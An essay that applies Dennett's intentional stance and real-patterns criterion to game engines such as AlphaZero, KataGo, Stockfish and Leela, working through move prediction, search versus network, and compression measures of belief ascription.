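# Do game-playing programs have beliefs? Dennett's intentional stance and real patterns applied to AlphaZero and KataGo

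## Game engines and Dennett's three ways of predicting them

A Go player reviewing a finished game with a computer might remark, "KataGo believes this group is alive." KataGo is a free program that plays the board game Go at a superhuman level. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually of 19 by 19 lines, and a player captures enemy stones by filling every empty point next to them. A group of stones is alive when the opponent cannot capture it, however well the opponent plays. The remark ascribes a belief to a machine, and it could be a figure of speech, a short way of saying what the program will do next, or true. The player can leave that open, but anyone who wants to know whether such programs have beliefs has to decide which it is and say what evidence would warrant the remark.

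In *Intentional Systems* (1971), the philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed predicting a program's moves by treating it as a rational player. The predictor ascribes to the program the information and goals relevant to its situation, works out the most reasonable move, and sees whether the program makes it. Dennett called this adopting the intentional stance, and his first example was a chess computer. Before applying the stance to KataGo, we have to specify whether the name means the neural network alone or the complete program, because the two can choose different moves in the same position.

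### How an AlphaZero-type engine chooses a move

KataGo follows the design of DeepMind's AlphaZero. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) applied one learning method to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, training a separate copy for each game and supplying no knowledge beyond the rules. In matches of 100 games, AlphaZero beat the champion chess program Stockfish by 28 wins to none, with 72 draws, and the champion shogi program Elmo by 90 wins to 8. AlphaZero did this without the features, written and tuned by human experts, that Stockfish used to judge positions. It also examined far fewer chess positions, about 80,000 a second compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

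A complete program of this kind, called an engine, combines a neural network with a search. The network takes a position and outputs a policy, which gives each legal move a probability, and a value estimate, which indicates how likely the side to move is to win. AlphaZero's value estimate ranges from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.

The search tries out sequences of future moves before the engine commits itself to one. Each trial, or playout, starts from the current position and goes down one line of play until it reaches a position that the search has not yet examined. The network evaluates that position, and the result enters the running average of every move along the line. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, the paper that introduced KataGo, gives the rule for choosing which move to follow at each step. The playout takes the move $c$ with the highest score on

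$$V(c) + 1.1\,P(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_{c'} N(c')}}{1+N(c)}$$

Here $V(c)$ is the average value found so far beneath the move, $P(c)$ is the probability that the policy gives it, and $N(c)$ is the number of playouts that have gone through it. The sum counts the playouts through all the alternatives. The first term is high for moves that have turned out well, and the second is high for moves that the policy favours but few playouts have explored.

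The search can lead the engine to play a different move from the one the policy favours, as this invented example shows. Suppose that move A adds a defensive stone to a group, while move B plays elsewhere. The policy gives A a probability of 0.7 and B 0.2. After 100 playouts, 80 have gone through A, with an average value of 0.10, and 20 through B, with an average of 0.30. The formula then scores A at about 0.20 and B at about 0.40, so the next playout goes to B. If the averages hold, B eventually overtakes A in playouts, and since AlphaZero picks its move by these counts, it plays B. The engine therefore treats the group as safe without defence, although the policy alone would have defended it.

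Self-play ties the two parts together. Starting from random parameters, the engine plays against itself, searching before every move, and stores each position along with the search's distribution over moves, $\pi$, and the final result of the game, $z$. Training then adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to reduce the quantity

$$(z-v)^2 - \pi^{\top}\log p + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term grows when the value estimate $v$ differs from the game's result. The second grows when the policy $p$ differs from the search's move probabilities, and the third keeps the parameters small. The adjusted network guides the search in the next round of games. This makes the search stronger, which gives the network a better target.

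KataGo's main contribution was to reduce the computation this requires. The main training run that Wu reported took 19 days on about 27 graphics processors. KataGo surpassed ELF OpenGo, Facebook's replication of AlphaZero, with roughly a fiftieth of the computation. In summer 2026, KataGo moved to transformers, the type of network behind large language models, according to *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, an announcement by the Go analysis service AI Sensei.

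Wu added an output to KataGo's network that predicts which player will own each point on the board when the game ends. A surviving group's points stay with its owner, so this output gives some evidence of whether KataGo believes the group is alive. That evidence is limited for two reasons. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) points out that the output plays no part in choosing moves and serves only to speed up training. For some groups, the network also has nothing to work out, because its input already marks areas that an algorithm can prove safe even if the opponent moves any number of times in a row. Attributing a belief to KataGo is more informative for groups whose survival depends on reading ahead.

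### The network alone and the network with search

AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's Go-only predecessor, shows most clearly how far apart the network and the full engine can be. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues entered the bare network in a tournament as a separate player that always made the move to which its policy gave the highest probability. It reached a rating of 3,055 on the Elo scale, on which a lead of 200 points corresponds to a 75 per cent chance of winning. The same network with search reached 5,185. The bare network came within 100 points of the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the European champion in 2015, but it would hardly ever win a game against the full engine.

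Researchers do not always study the network and search together. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) examined the network without search to capture what they called the "intuitive" side of its chess, and noted that AlphaZero plays at a superhuman level with search. A finding about how the network grasps king safety therefore may not apply to the full engine, and a brilliant move by the engine need not reflect anything in the network's policy.

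Anyone who ascribes a belief has to specify whether it belongs to the network or the engine. In the invented example, "the network believes the group needs defending" and "the engine believes the group is alive" could both be warranted without contradiction. The amount of search matters too, because an engine stopped after 100 playouts may choose a different move from the same engine after 10,000. "KataGo believes this group is alive" is thus short for something like "KataGo, with this network and this many playouts, believes that this group is alive in this position."

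### Three stances towards a chess computer

Dennett asked how someone sitting down against a chess computer might foresee its moves, and described three methods.

Taking the physical stance means predicting a system's behaviour from its physical state and the laws of nature. In principle, one could predict every move of a game this way by tracing the effects of the input through the circuits to the typed reply, though Dennett thought this would be pointless and enormously laborious. The physical stance is most useful when something breaks, because it is the only one of the three that can predict a malfunction. For example, one can predict without any chess theory that an unplugged computer will not reply.

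Taking the design stance means predicting what a system will do from what its parts are for, assuming that they work. An engineer does this when reading a circuit diagram, and so does a typist who expects the typewriter's bell to ring near the margin. The parts can be as large as a component that generates strategies or as small as a transistor. Someone who knows every instruction in a chess program can predict its reply to a move by following them.

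An opponent who takes the intentional stance ignores how the program works. The opponent considers the computer's goals (checkmate, winning pieces, defence), the constraints of the rules, and the information the computer has, including any misinformation. The opponent then predicts that the computer will make the most rational move given all of these. This prediction assumes that the machine is working and that it is well designed for its purpose.

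Dennett held that the best chess programs of 1971 were already practically beyond prediction from the design stance, even for their designers. This is hard to dispute for AlphaZero's individual moves. In the version that McGrath and colleagues studied, the main body of the network computes 16,384 numbers at each of 20 layers, or about 330,000 for one position, and in self-play the engine ran 800 playouts for every move. Running a second copy of the engine would predict the move, but only by repeating all of that computation. The network's parameters also came from training rather than from a designer's choices.

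We can still make successful predictions from the design stance if they are coarser. Wu reasoned that predicting ownership should help the network learn, because a lost game shows only that something went wrong, while a mistaken ownership prediction shows where on the board. Consistent with this, a trial run without the ownership and score predictions needed about 1.65 times as much training to reach the same strength. So Dennett's claim holds for the next move in a difficult position, but not for everything an engine does.

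Dennett wrote that one can switch stances at will without inconsistency, taking the intentional stance as the computer's opponent, the design stance as its redesigner and the physical stance as its repairman. Wu was a redesigner. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, was an opponent in July 2026, when he beat KataGo two games to one with a two-stone head start and the engine limited to 20 seconds a move, according to 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026). During the match, the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚報 remarked in *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) that when an AI leaves an unsettled group alone, its human opponents feel almost certain that it has a follow-up ready, and that they do best to avoid fights. These players are using the intentional stance, because they infer from the engine's neglect of the group what it believes about the group's prospects and plan accordingly.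 The newspaper did not report how often the inference is right.

Such predictions are precarious, as Dennett stressed. The opponent may not know what information the machine has, or that information may not determine a single best move. The opponent may also be too weak to find the best move, as humans facing modern engines usually are. The method also fails wherever the machine's design has a weakness, as KataGo's blunders show.

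### From "as if" to true believers

In 1971 Dennett defined an intentional system as one whose behaviour people can at least sometimes explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. A thing counts as an intentional system only in relation to the strategies of someone trying to explain or predict it. The definition does not imply that the system really has beliefs, and Dennett thought doubts about whether it does were misplaced. Someone predicting the system would make the same calculation and arrive at the same move whether they called the ascribed states beliefs, "belief-analogues" or "information complexes". He added that a chess computer's rationality is "pinched and artificial", and that we treat it *as if* it had beliefs.

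The word "belief" still means something here, because even the cautious vocabulary requires more than information stored in a system. Dennett's example is a man who owns an encyclopaedia in a language he cannot read. He possesses the information in some sense, but not in the sense that would help anyone predict what he will do. KataGo's ownership output calls for the same caution. A high number shows that the network has computed something about the group's survival, but ascribing a belief to the engine is a claim about whether it plays accordingly.

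Ten years later, Dennett (1981) took a stronger position in *True Believers*, arguing that any system whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts well is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". To believe a particular proposition is to be such a system and to have that proposition among one's beliefs on the most predictive interpretation. He again used the example of a chess computer, which this time declines to capture a knight because it "knows" that it would lose its rook. Adopting the stance is still a free choice, but how well it works is an objective fact, which Dennett tied to real patterns in behaviour. He cited the 1971 paper as evidence that he had always held this view, but that paper does not fully support this. In 1971 he had declined to say that intentional systems really have beliefs, whereas by 1981 he held that having beliefs amounts to nothing more than being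 predictable in this way.

Dennett's 1981 view draws a stronger conclusion about KataGo than his 1971 view does, from much the same evidence. On the 1971 view, a good record of predictions makes "KataGo believes this group is alive" a useful thing to say. On the 1981 view, it can make the sentence true, provided that no rival interpretation predicts better, so the rivals must be tested too. Neither view lets us infer from the engine's moves how it is built. Dennett said in 1971 that a successful intentional prediction neither confirms nor refutes any particular account of a system's design, and in 1981 he treated it as a separate empirical question whether anything inside a believer's head matches the beliefs we ascribe.

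The first step is therefore to state the belief ascribed to the engine, naming the position, the network and the amount of search. The next is to derive a prediction about the next move from it, score that prediction over many positions, and compare the score with what simpler descriptions achieve. After that come dealing with the blunders and looking inside the network. The last step is to judge what commentators say the engine believes.

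## Turning a belief ascription into a prediction about the next move

"KataGo believes this group is alive" predicts a move only when combined with a goal and the assumption that KataGo does what its beliefs and goals make reasonable. In Dennett's procedure, the predictor therefore first ascribes a goal and information to the system, then works out the rational move. If the system plays something else, the predictor revises the ascribed information or goals before doubting the system's rationality.

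### The procedure in one chess position

Chess players name each square by a column letter, a to h, and a row number, 1 to 8. In an invented position, the engine plays White and has the move. White has a king on g1, a rook on a1, and pawns on f2, g2 and h2. Black has a king on g8, a rook on d8, and pawns on a7, f7, g7 and h7. Rooks move any distance along a row or column, so White's rook could capture the undefended pawn on a7. But that would take it off the bottom row, and Black could then checkmate by moving the rook to d1. White's king could not escape, because Black's rook would control the bottom row and White's own pawns block the squares in front of the king.

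The goal we ascribe to the engine is a hypothesis, which we test together with the belief against the engine's moves. The goal that seems obvious is to give checkmate, avoid being checkmated and, with lower priority, win pieces. AlphaZero's training rewarded winning, but that does not establish its goal. *Making the “stance” explicit*, a short forum post about Dennett's three stances, cautions that rewarding a system for an outcome during training does not show that the system has that outcome as its goal, or that it has any goal.

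The predictor next considers the engine's information, which includes the rules and the positions of all the pieces. Dennett noted that a prediction may also depend on what the computer knows about its opponent, such as an inability to see four moves ahead. An AlphaZero-type engine normally has no such knowledge, because its search chooses the opponent's replies by the same formula as its own moves. The predictor should therefore not expect White to take the pawn in the hope that Black will overlook the checkmate.

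White has 19 legal moves. Seven allow immediate checkmate: the six that take the rook up the a column, including the capture, and the one that puts it on d1, where Black's rook would capture it. Five more are safe but achieve nothing. The remaining seven, the six pawn moves and the king's move to f1, give the king a way out and so make the capture on a7 a real threat. The predictor can say that the engine will play one of these seven moves, but can't tell which one from the ascribed goal and information.

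All this assumes that the engine draws conclusions from what it knows. Dennett argued that without this assumption, ascribing beliefs has no predictive power, because a system that failed to draw conclusions might do something utterly stupid. But no engine draws every conclusion, so the predictor must also judge how far ahead the engine searches. Here the engine need only consider its own move and Black's reply.

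White might capture the pawn after all. Dennett observed that when people surprise us, we first suppose that they did not see or hear something, or that they care about different things, and only later question their rationality. The predictor might likewise suppose that the engine missed the checkmate, perhaps because someone ran the network without search, or that someone set it to lose. If no such revision helps, the predictor can abandon the intentional stance and extrapolate from the engine's past responses, which Dennett regarded as a kind of design stance.

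Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, built a chess player that calls for a revision of this sort. They had Stockfish 16 evaluate the moves in positions from 10 million human games and trained transformers to predict the evaluations. Their player chose the move with the highest predicted evaluation, without any search. A chess game is a draw if the same position occurs three times, so an observer will predict that a player who is winning avoids repetitions. This player failed to avoid them because its input described the current position and almost nothing of the game before it. If the observer stops ascribing any knowledge of earlier positions to the player, they can still treat it as rational and trying to win.

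Any belief ascription can be revised to fit what has already happened, so a good one should also predict something new. This one implies that other players without the game's history will also draw too often. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a similar transformer to choose Stockfish's preferred moves. It drew 41 per cent of its fastest games on the website Lichess, but only 5 per cent in a tournament against weakened versions of Stockfish, which can detect upcoming repetitions. The paper attributes the difference to repetition.

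### What a goal predicts and what beliefs add

Assuming only that a player wants to win rules out almost no moves, because nearly any move could be part of a plan for winning. To narrow them down, a predictor must add beliefs about where each move leads. Assuming that the player wants to win and is strong is enough to predict the result of the game.

Together with the goal, the ascription "it believes its king is unsafe" ruled out 12 of the 19 moves in the position above. It also predicts when the engine will behave differently. If White's pawn stood on h3 instead of h2, the king could escape to h2, and the engine should take the pawn on a7. An observer who had only noticed that the engine leaves such pawns alone would not expect it to take this one.

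Predicting a move from "It believes this group is alive" takes more care. In Go, a group is permanently safe once it surrounds two separate empty points, called eyes, because the opponent cannot fill both at once. Suppose the opponent has hemmed in a group whose only inner space is four empty points in a row. The group is already alive because if the opponent plays on one of the two middle points, the owner plays on the other and has two eyes. An engine that believes this and wants to win will not defend the group while it can gain anything elsewhere.

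But an engine that believes the group is dead will also leave it alone, since any stone it added would be wasted. The engine's reply to an attack shows which belief it has. When the opponent plays on one middle point, an engine that believes the group is alive should play on the other, a single point out of perhaps 200 legal moves. An engine that believes the group is dead will play elsewhere. This test works only if saving the group is worth more than any other move on the board, because a good player may trade away a living group for something larger. The players in July 2026 who thought the engine had a follow-up ready because it neglected a group were relying on evidence that is less informative than its reply to an attack.

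### Predicting a player stronger than oneself

Working out the most rational move is the hardest step when the engine plays better than the predictor. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, imagined watching the world champion Garry Kasparov play an ordinary grandmaster, "Mr. G". With only modest skill at chess, Yudkowsky would guess the same move for either player in any given position. His belief that Kasparov is better is still testable, because it implies that the game will end in one of the many positions where Kasparov has won. Similarly, a passenger in a strange city may be unable to predict any of the turns a friend will take to the airport, yet be confident of arriving there.

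Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* (named after the novelist Vernor Vinge) is a later discussion of the same idea. It argues that the difficulty is unavoidable because anyone who could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov in 1997, could play equally well by making those moves. It then introduces an imaginary player, RandomBlue. On each turn an observer assigns probabilities to Deep Blue's possible moves, and RandomBlue picks its move at random according to those probabilities. The observer's forecast of the next move is the same for both players, but the observer expects Deep Blue to do far better. An unexpected move by Deep Blue suggests that it has found something better than the observer saw, whereas an unexpected move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

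Knowing that Deep Blue is trying to win, and is good at it, therefore does not improve the observer's forecasts of single moves. A test of "it wants to win" should also count the results of games. A weak observer can more easily test ascribed beliefs about particular features of a position, because some positions are simple enough for the observer to find the good moves. A beginner can see why White must not take the pawn on a7, and so can predict that the strongest engine in the world will not take it.

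In harder positions, the observer can still rule out moves without being able to name the one the engine will play. In a footnote to *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett argued that people's unpredictability is interesting only against a background of routine predictability. He said the same of chess, where the intentional stance "can usually eliminate only ninety percent of the legal moves". A chess position has about 30 legal moves on average, according to Ruoss and colleagues, so about three would remain.

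Dennett gave no measurements, but data from Mészáros and colleagues allow a rough check. They recorded how often their transformer's move was among Stockfish 17's top moves. On ordinary positions, it was in the top three 79 per cent of the time, the top five 87 per cent and the top ten 94 per cent. Someone who eliminated nine moves in ten by keeping only Stockfish's top three would therefore be wrong in about one position in five. This check uses a very strong program to predict a much weaker one, so Dennett's figure for a human facing a chess computer remains an estimate.

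*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) defines two grades of predictability for systems that choose whatever they believe will have the best results. Such a system is weakly predictable in a new situation if observers can use its past behaviour to rule out at least one option, and strongly predictable if they can rule out all but one. A prediction that narrows 30 moves to three does much more than the weak grade requires but falls short of the strong one.

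### Using one engine to predict another

A predictor who cannot find the best move can use another program to find it. For example, they could run Stockfish on a position and predict that Leela Chess Zero, an open-source re-creation of AlphaZero, will play Stockfish's first choice. The two programs search differently, so Stockfish's choice is evidence about Leela's mainly because both are good at finding winning moves. The predictor is still taking the intentional stance, because they assume that Leela has a goal and pursues it rationally, and they use Stockfish to work out which move that implies. They have not yet ascribed a particular belief to Leela.

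Predicting Leela's next move by running a second copy is different because it is a simulation and assumes nothing about goals. The copy would predict the original equally well if both were trying to lose.

Networks that imitate players can also predict moves without anyone ascribing beliefs or goals to the players. Maia-2, which *Playing Dumb* (2026) describes, predicts the moves of human chess players, mistakes included, from the position and the two players' ratings. *Matilda* (2026) notes that KataGo has a human-imitation network that does the same for Go. The players in this case are people and do have beliefs, but the predictions don't depend on ascribing them, so a good match rate is not in itself evidence for a belief ascription.

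Ruoss and colleagues compared two ways of predicting Stockfish's moves, the second of which resembles intentional prediction. They trained one network to predict the move directly, and another to estimate how Stockfish would rate a position. For the second, they assumed that Stockfish would choose the move leading to the position rated worst for its opponent. With almost the same amount of training data, the direct network matched Stockfish's move 56.7 per cent of the time and the rating network 58.5 per cent. The advantage is small, and a network may just learn more from a rating than from a move. But in a tournament the rating network finished 257 Elo points ahead, which corresponds to scoring about 80 per cent against the other. As with Deep Blue and RandomBlue, similar accuracy in predicting single moves went with a large difference in results.

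*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports more recent match rates for both Leela and human players. The same group's program, Maia-3, is the most accurate predictor of human moves so far, according to *Matilda*.

| Predictor | Player predicted | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|
| Small transformer trained on Stockfish's evaluations of moves (Ruoss and colleagues) | Stockfish 16 | 63% |
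| Small transformer trained on Leela's games (Monroe and colleagues) | Leela Chess Zero with search | 58.5% |
| Large transformer trained on Stockfish 16's moves (Mészáros and colleagues) | Stockfish 17 | 56.3% |
| Stockfish 17 (Mészáros and colleagues) | Stockfish 16 | 63% |
| Maia-3 (Monroe and colleagues) | Humans on Lichess | 57.1% |

With 30 legal moves, random guessing would succeed about 3 per cent of the time, so all these predictors do well. They still miss about two moves in five, but even one version of Stockfish does no better at predicting another. Mészáros and colleagues tested this on 100 ordinary positions, and a much deeper search raised the success rate only to 64 per cent. But when they gave Stockfish 17 puzzles that each had only one good move, it found that move 99 per cent of the time. Most of the misses in ordinary positions therefore probably occur because several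 moves are good. Monroe and colleagues say that no predictor of Leela could approach 100 per cent for the same reason, and also because Leela's self-play involves chance.

In a position with five equally good moves, a predictor can be right about everything the engine believes and still name the wrong move four times out of five. It is fairer to count any move the belief ascription allows as a success, provided the predictor lists those moves beforehand, than to count only an exact match. Another fairer test is to use positions where the belief makes the difference between a good move and a bad one.

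The predictor's strength also matters. Monroe and colleagues found that weak human players' moves are simple but erratic, so prediction accuracy levels off at around 50 per cent. Strong players are more consistent but harder to model, and larger networks improved predictions most for them. If the same holds for engines, a superhuman program may be quite predictable to another program of equal strength and still baffle a human.

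### Blaming a wrong move on a belief or a goal

When a prediction fails, the predictor has to decide which ascription to change. Dennett accepted that this is circular, since a system's actions reveal its beliefs only given its desires, and its desires only given its beliefs. With living creatures, the predictor can narrow the possible ascriptions by relying on their need to survive, regularities in their behaviour, and the assumption that natural selection has designed them well. With a game engine, the predictor relies on the rules and the training instead of the need to survive.

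A single move can fit more than one account of what a program wants. In one game from Ruoss and colleagues, their smallest transformer could force checkmate in three moves against a human opponent, but chose a different check that forced it in five. An observer who thinks the program wants to win quickly will conclude that it overlooked the shorter route. An observer who thinks it wants only the highest chance of winning will say it had no reason to prefer either route. The program's training favours the second account, because the researchers had labelled every forced checkmate as a 100 per cent chance of winning, however long it took. If that account is right, the program should drift between winning plans without finishing the game, and it sometimes did.

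Collecting more moves does not always help. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that a system's behaviour cannot be uniquely divided into a goal and a method of pursuing it. An engine that wants to win and always picks the best move will play exactly like one that wants to lose and always picks the worst move for losing. They also showed that preferring the simpler account is not enough to identify the true one, so some assumption about what counts as reasonable has to come from outside the observations. Dennett's procedure assumes that the system is rational until everything else has failed. This rules out the engine that wants to lose but always picks the worst move for it. The moves cannot confirm the assumption, however, because interpreting them at all depends on it.

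An observer who knows an AI's goal and can assume it is rational may still be unable to identify its beliefs. Bellot and colleagues give the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments for patients whose blood pressure also affects the outcome. They construct two sets of beliefs about how these factors interact that both fit everything the observer has seen. If a second drug then holds the patients' blood pressure at a fixed level, the first treatment is better under one set of beliefs and the second is better under the other, so the observer cannot tell which the AI will choose.

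With a game engine, the observer can set up the new situation and see which move the engine chooses. In the earlier example, White took the pawn on a7 and allowed checkmate, either because it missed the threat or because it wanted to lose. The observer can restore the position without that pawn and let the engine choose again. An engine that wants to lose should still allow the checkmate. One that missed the threat no longer has a pawn to capture by moving its rook off the bottom row, so it should allow the checkmate only by accident.

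## Measuring how much the ascription compresses the record of play

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett proposed that a description captures a real pattern in some data if the description, including its exceptions, takes fewer bits than listing the data item by item. An observer who adds a new belief for every surprising move can fit any record of play, but the criterion excludes the resulting list of beliefs because it grows as fast as the record. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) likewise treats memorisation in neural networks as the limiting case in which nothing is compressed.

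### Black squares and noise

Dennett's example is a set of six pictures, which he called frames, each made of 900 dots in ten rows of ninety. Every row alternates ten black dots with ten white ones, so a clean frame shows five black squares. Dennett's program then added random noise, very little in frame D and so much in frame F that nobody can see the squares. A frame can be sent as a bit map, a dot-by-dot listing that takes 900 bits. Sending the rule and a list of the dots that break it takes fewer bits for frame D, but frame F has so many exceptions that listing them cancels the saving.

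How much noise a pattern can survive depends on how efficiently the sender encodes the exceptions. Pointing to one dot among 900 takes nearly 10 bits, so a plain list of exceptions becomes longer than the bit map once about a tenth of the dots are wrong. Frames A and C have 25 per cent noise, but a code that uses short signals for common events and long ones for rare events could still mark their exceptions in about 730 bits, so the squares are a real pattern there too, though a faint one. If half the dots were wrong, even that code would need 900 bits, as many as the bit map.

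Dennett also considered naming the frames A to F and sending only the letter. This doesn't work as a general method of compression, because a system with a name for every possible 900-dot frame would need names 900 bits long. A description counts as short here only if it belongs to a general system that could also have described other data.

Two people can find different real patterns in the same data. Dennett imagined Jones and Brown betting on the next dot. Jones uses a simple rule and accepts many errors. Brown has found some order in what Jones dismisses as noise, which lowers his error rate to perhaps 5 per cent, but he has to work much harder for each prediction. Brown may call Jones's pattern a mere appearance. Jones can reply that his simple rule lets him place more bets and make just as much money. Dennett thought there might be no fact about which of them is right.

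### A chess player in the Game of Life

Dennett extended this to beliefs using the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life. The game takes place on a grid of cells that are either on or off, and each cell has eight neighbours. At each step, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three turns on or stays on, and every other cell turns off or stays off. Anyone who applies this rule to the whole grid can predict its future perfectly.

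Some groups of cells behave like objects. A glider, made of five cells, travels diagonally across the grid, and another configuration, the eater, can destroy it in four ticks. An observer who thinks in terms of gliders and eaters can predict much faster than one who computes every cell, but will go wrong if stray debris hits one of the objects. One could in principle use such objects to build a computer able to run any program. Dennett quotes an estimate that a self-reproducing machine containing such a computer would occupy about 10 trillion cells. Displaying it with cells a millimetre wide would require a screen three kilometres across.

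Such a computer could play chess against itself. An observer who did not know this would see only a vast array of flickering dots. After learning it and working out which streams of gliders stood for which chess moves, the observer could take the intentional stance and predict the next stream by looking for a good move. Dennett called the reduction in computation "stupendous", since the observer works out White's best move in their head instead of computing trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of ticks.

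### Counting bits per move

To apply the criterion to an engine, we need to count both the bits that state the description and the bits that correct it. For a description $H$ and data $D$, the two-part code is

$$L_{\text{total}} = L(H) + L(D \mid H)$$

The first term is the length of the description, and the second is the length of the data for someone who already has the description. *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction* (Gładziejewski, 2025) gives an example with the 16-bit string 0110111001101110, counting one bit per wrong digit and nothing for the instruction to repeat. Repeating "01" eight times takes 2 bits to state and gets 10 digits wrong, for a total of 12 bits. Repeating "01101111" twice takes 8 bits and gets 2 digits wrong, for a total of 10. Copying out the string takes 16.

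The second description is the best of these three, but repeating "01101110" twice would take 8 bits and make no errors. In general, no procedure can find the best description, because the Kolmogorov complexity of data, the length of the shortest program that outputs it, is not computable. An observer can therefore show that a belief ascription is shorter than a list of the moves, but not that it is the shortest possible description.

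Suppose an engine has 35 legal moves in every position. Recording which one it played takes $\log_2 35 \approx 5.13$ bits. Suppose also that an observer's account of its beliefs and goals eliminates ninety per cent of the moves, which is Dennett's figure, leaving 3.5 on average. If the engine always played one of the remaining moves, recording it would take only $\log_2 3.5 \approx 1.81$ bits.

If the shortlist is right 90 per cent of the time, the record must also show whether each move was on it. This costs 0.47 bits per move on average, because the answer is nearly always yes. When the answer is no, picking out one of the other 31.5 moves takes 4.98 bits. The average cost is

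$$0.47 + 0.9 \times 1.81 + 0.1 \times 4.98 \approx 2.59 \text{ bits}$$

The shortlist thus saves 2.54 bits per move. If the scheme that produces it takes 2,000 bits to state, or about 250 characters of ordinary text, the savings offset those bits after about 790 moves. That is roughly 20 games in which the engine makes 40 moves each. A shortlist of 3.5 moves chosen at random would include the move played a tenth of the time. The same calculation gives 5.13 bits per move for that shortlist, so it would save nothing.

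The same calculation applies to Brown's extra work. The transformer that Ruoss and colleagues built drew games it was winning because it had almost no information about earlier positions. An observer could treat those draws as noise, as Jones would, or add a clause about the missing information, as Brown would. If the clause took 300 bits and raised the shortlist's success rate from 90 to 92 per cent, it would save 0.13 bits per move and offset its own length after about 2,300 moves.

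A single belief is harder to justify by this standard, because it affects so few moves. Suñé and Martínez, in *Real patterns and indispensability*, note that most patterns that scientists study are partial in this way. Biologists study stretches of DNA that are rich in one particular pair of bases, for example, although their locations are not enough to reconstruct the genome. "KataGo believes this group is alive" is also partial. When the opponent attacks a group with four empty points in a row, the ascription predicts one reply among perhaps 200. If it is right 95 per cent of the time, it saves about 7 bits per reply, which is less than one character of text, so stating it takes more bits than it saves on one reply. A general rule that KataGo treats groups of this shape as alive might take 40 characters, or 320 bits, but would save slightly more than that over 46 attacks. The case for the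 single belief therefore depends on the general scheme it follows from.

### The training code as a rival description

An engine that learns by self-play has another short description, its training code. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) points out that AlphaZero's network is large, but that it was produced from the rules of the game and a learning algorithm, both simple to describe. Someone with the code and the seed for its random-number generator could in principle regenerate the network and every game it played against itself. In practice, training on many processors rarely repeats exactly, because small differences in timing change the results, but a programmer could remove or record those differences.

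The following invented figures compare the training code with an ascription of beliefs and goals, for an engine whose randomness is fixed entirely by the seed.

| Description | Bits to state | Bits per move | Work for the predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of moves | 0 | 5.13 | None |
| Beliefs and goals | 2,000 | 2.59 | Finding good moves |
| Training code and seed | 1 million | 0 | The whole training run, then a search for each move |
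| Trained network and search code | 100 million | 0 | A search for each move |

The list is the shortest description for records of up to 790 moves, and the ascription is the shortest from there to about 385,000 moves. Beyond that, the training code is shorter than either, and it makes no errors. Someone who predicts from the code is taking the design stance. If length were all that mattered, the design stance would be the best choice for every sufficiently long record.

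This still leaves the ascription a real pattern by Dennett's definition, because it is shorter than the list of moves, but it raises a problem for that definition. Dennett wrote that a pattern exists if a shorter description exists, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". A short program that only imitates randomness produced the noise in the frames. If frame F were large enough, this program and its seed would be shorter than the bit map, so the frame would contain a real pattern. Yet Dennett took frame F to show that there is something self-contradictory about a pattern nobody can discern.

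The Game of Life raises the same difficulty. Conway's rule and the starting grid already describe everything the chess player will ever do, without error, so nobody needs the intentional stance to shorten that description. The stance saves the work of computing the cells, which the definition does not mention. Dennett does mention this work in a footnote elsewhere in the paper, where he says that the physical stance gives the most reliable predictions but that the computation it requires is usually "unbearable".

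### Counting the cost of computation

Finzi and colleagues propose a measure that includes this cost. They keep the two-part code but admit only programs that finish within a time limit $T$:

$$\min_{P \in \mathcal{P}_T} \left\{\, |P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{P(X)}\right] \right\}$$

Here $\mathcal{P}_T$ is the set of programs that can assign a probability to the data $X$ within the time limit, and $|P|$ is the length of program $P$. The second term is the average number of bits needed to record the data using the program's probabilities. The length of the chosen program, which Finzi and colleagues call epiplexity, measures how much structure an observer with that much time can find. The second term measures how much still looks random to that observer.

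This removes the difficulty with frame F. The paper proves that the output of a good pseudorandom generator looks almost entirely random, with almost no structure, to any observer whose computing time grows only moderately with the length of the data, so frame F contains no pattern for an observer who does not have the seed.

The time limit also changes the comparison between descriptions of the engine. KataGo's training took weeks, so a predictor with a minute per move cannot start from the training code, but someone who already has the trained network can still run a copy of the engine. With the training code ruled out, the figures in the table make the ascription the shortest description up to about 39 million moves, instead of 385,000. A person with no computer can use neither the code nor the network, which leaves the ascription and the list, and the ascription is shorter on any record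 longer than 790 moves.

An experiment in the same paper shows how an observer's resources can determine which patterns are worth using. The researchers trained transformers to predict a system like the Game of Life but with a single row of cells. Some predicted the final state directly, while others worked through the intermediate states. With little computation, the direct predictors did better, and they learned more structure as their computation increased. The researchers think these networks were learning about gliders and their collisions. Beyond a certain amount of computation, the step-by-step predictors suddenly did better, probably because they had learned to apply the underlying rule, and the best description became much shorter.

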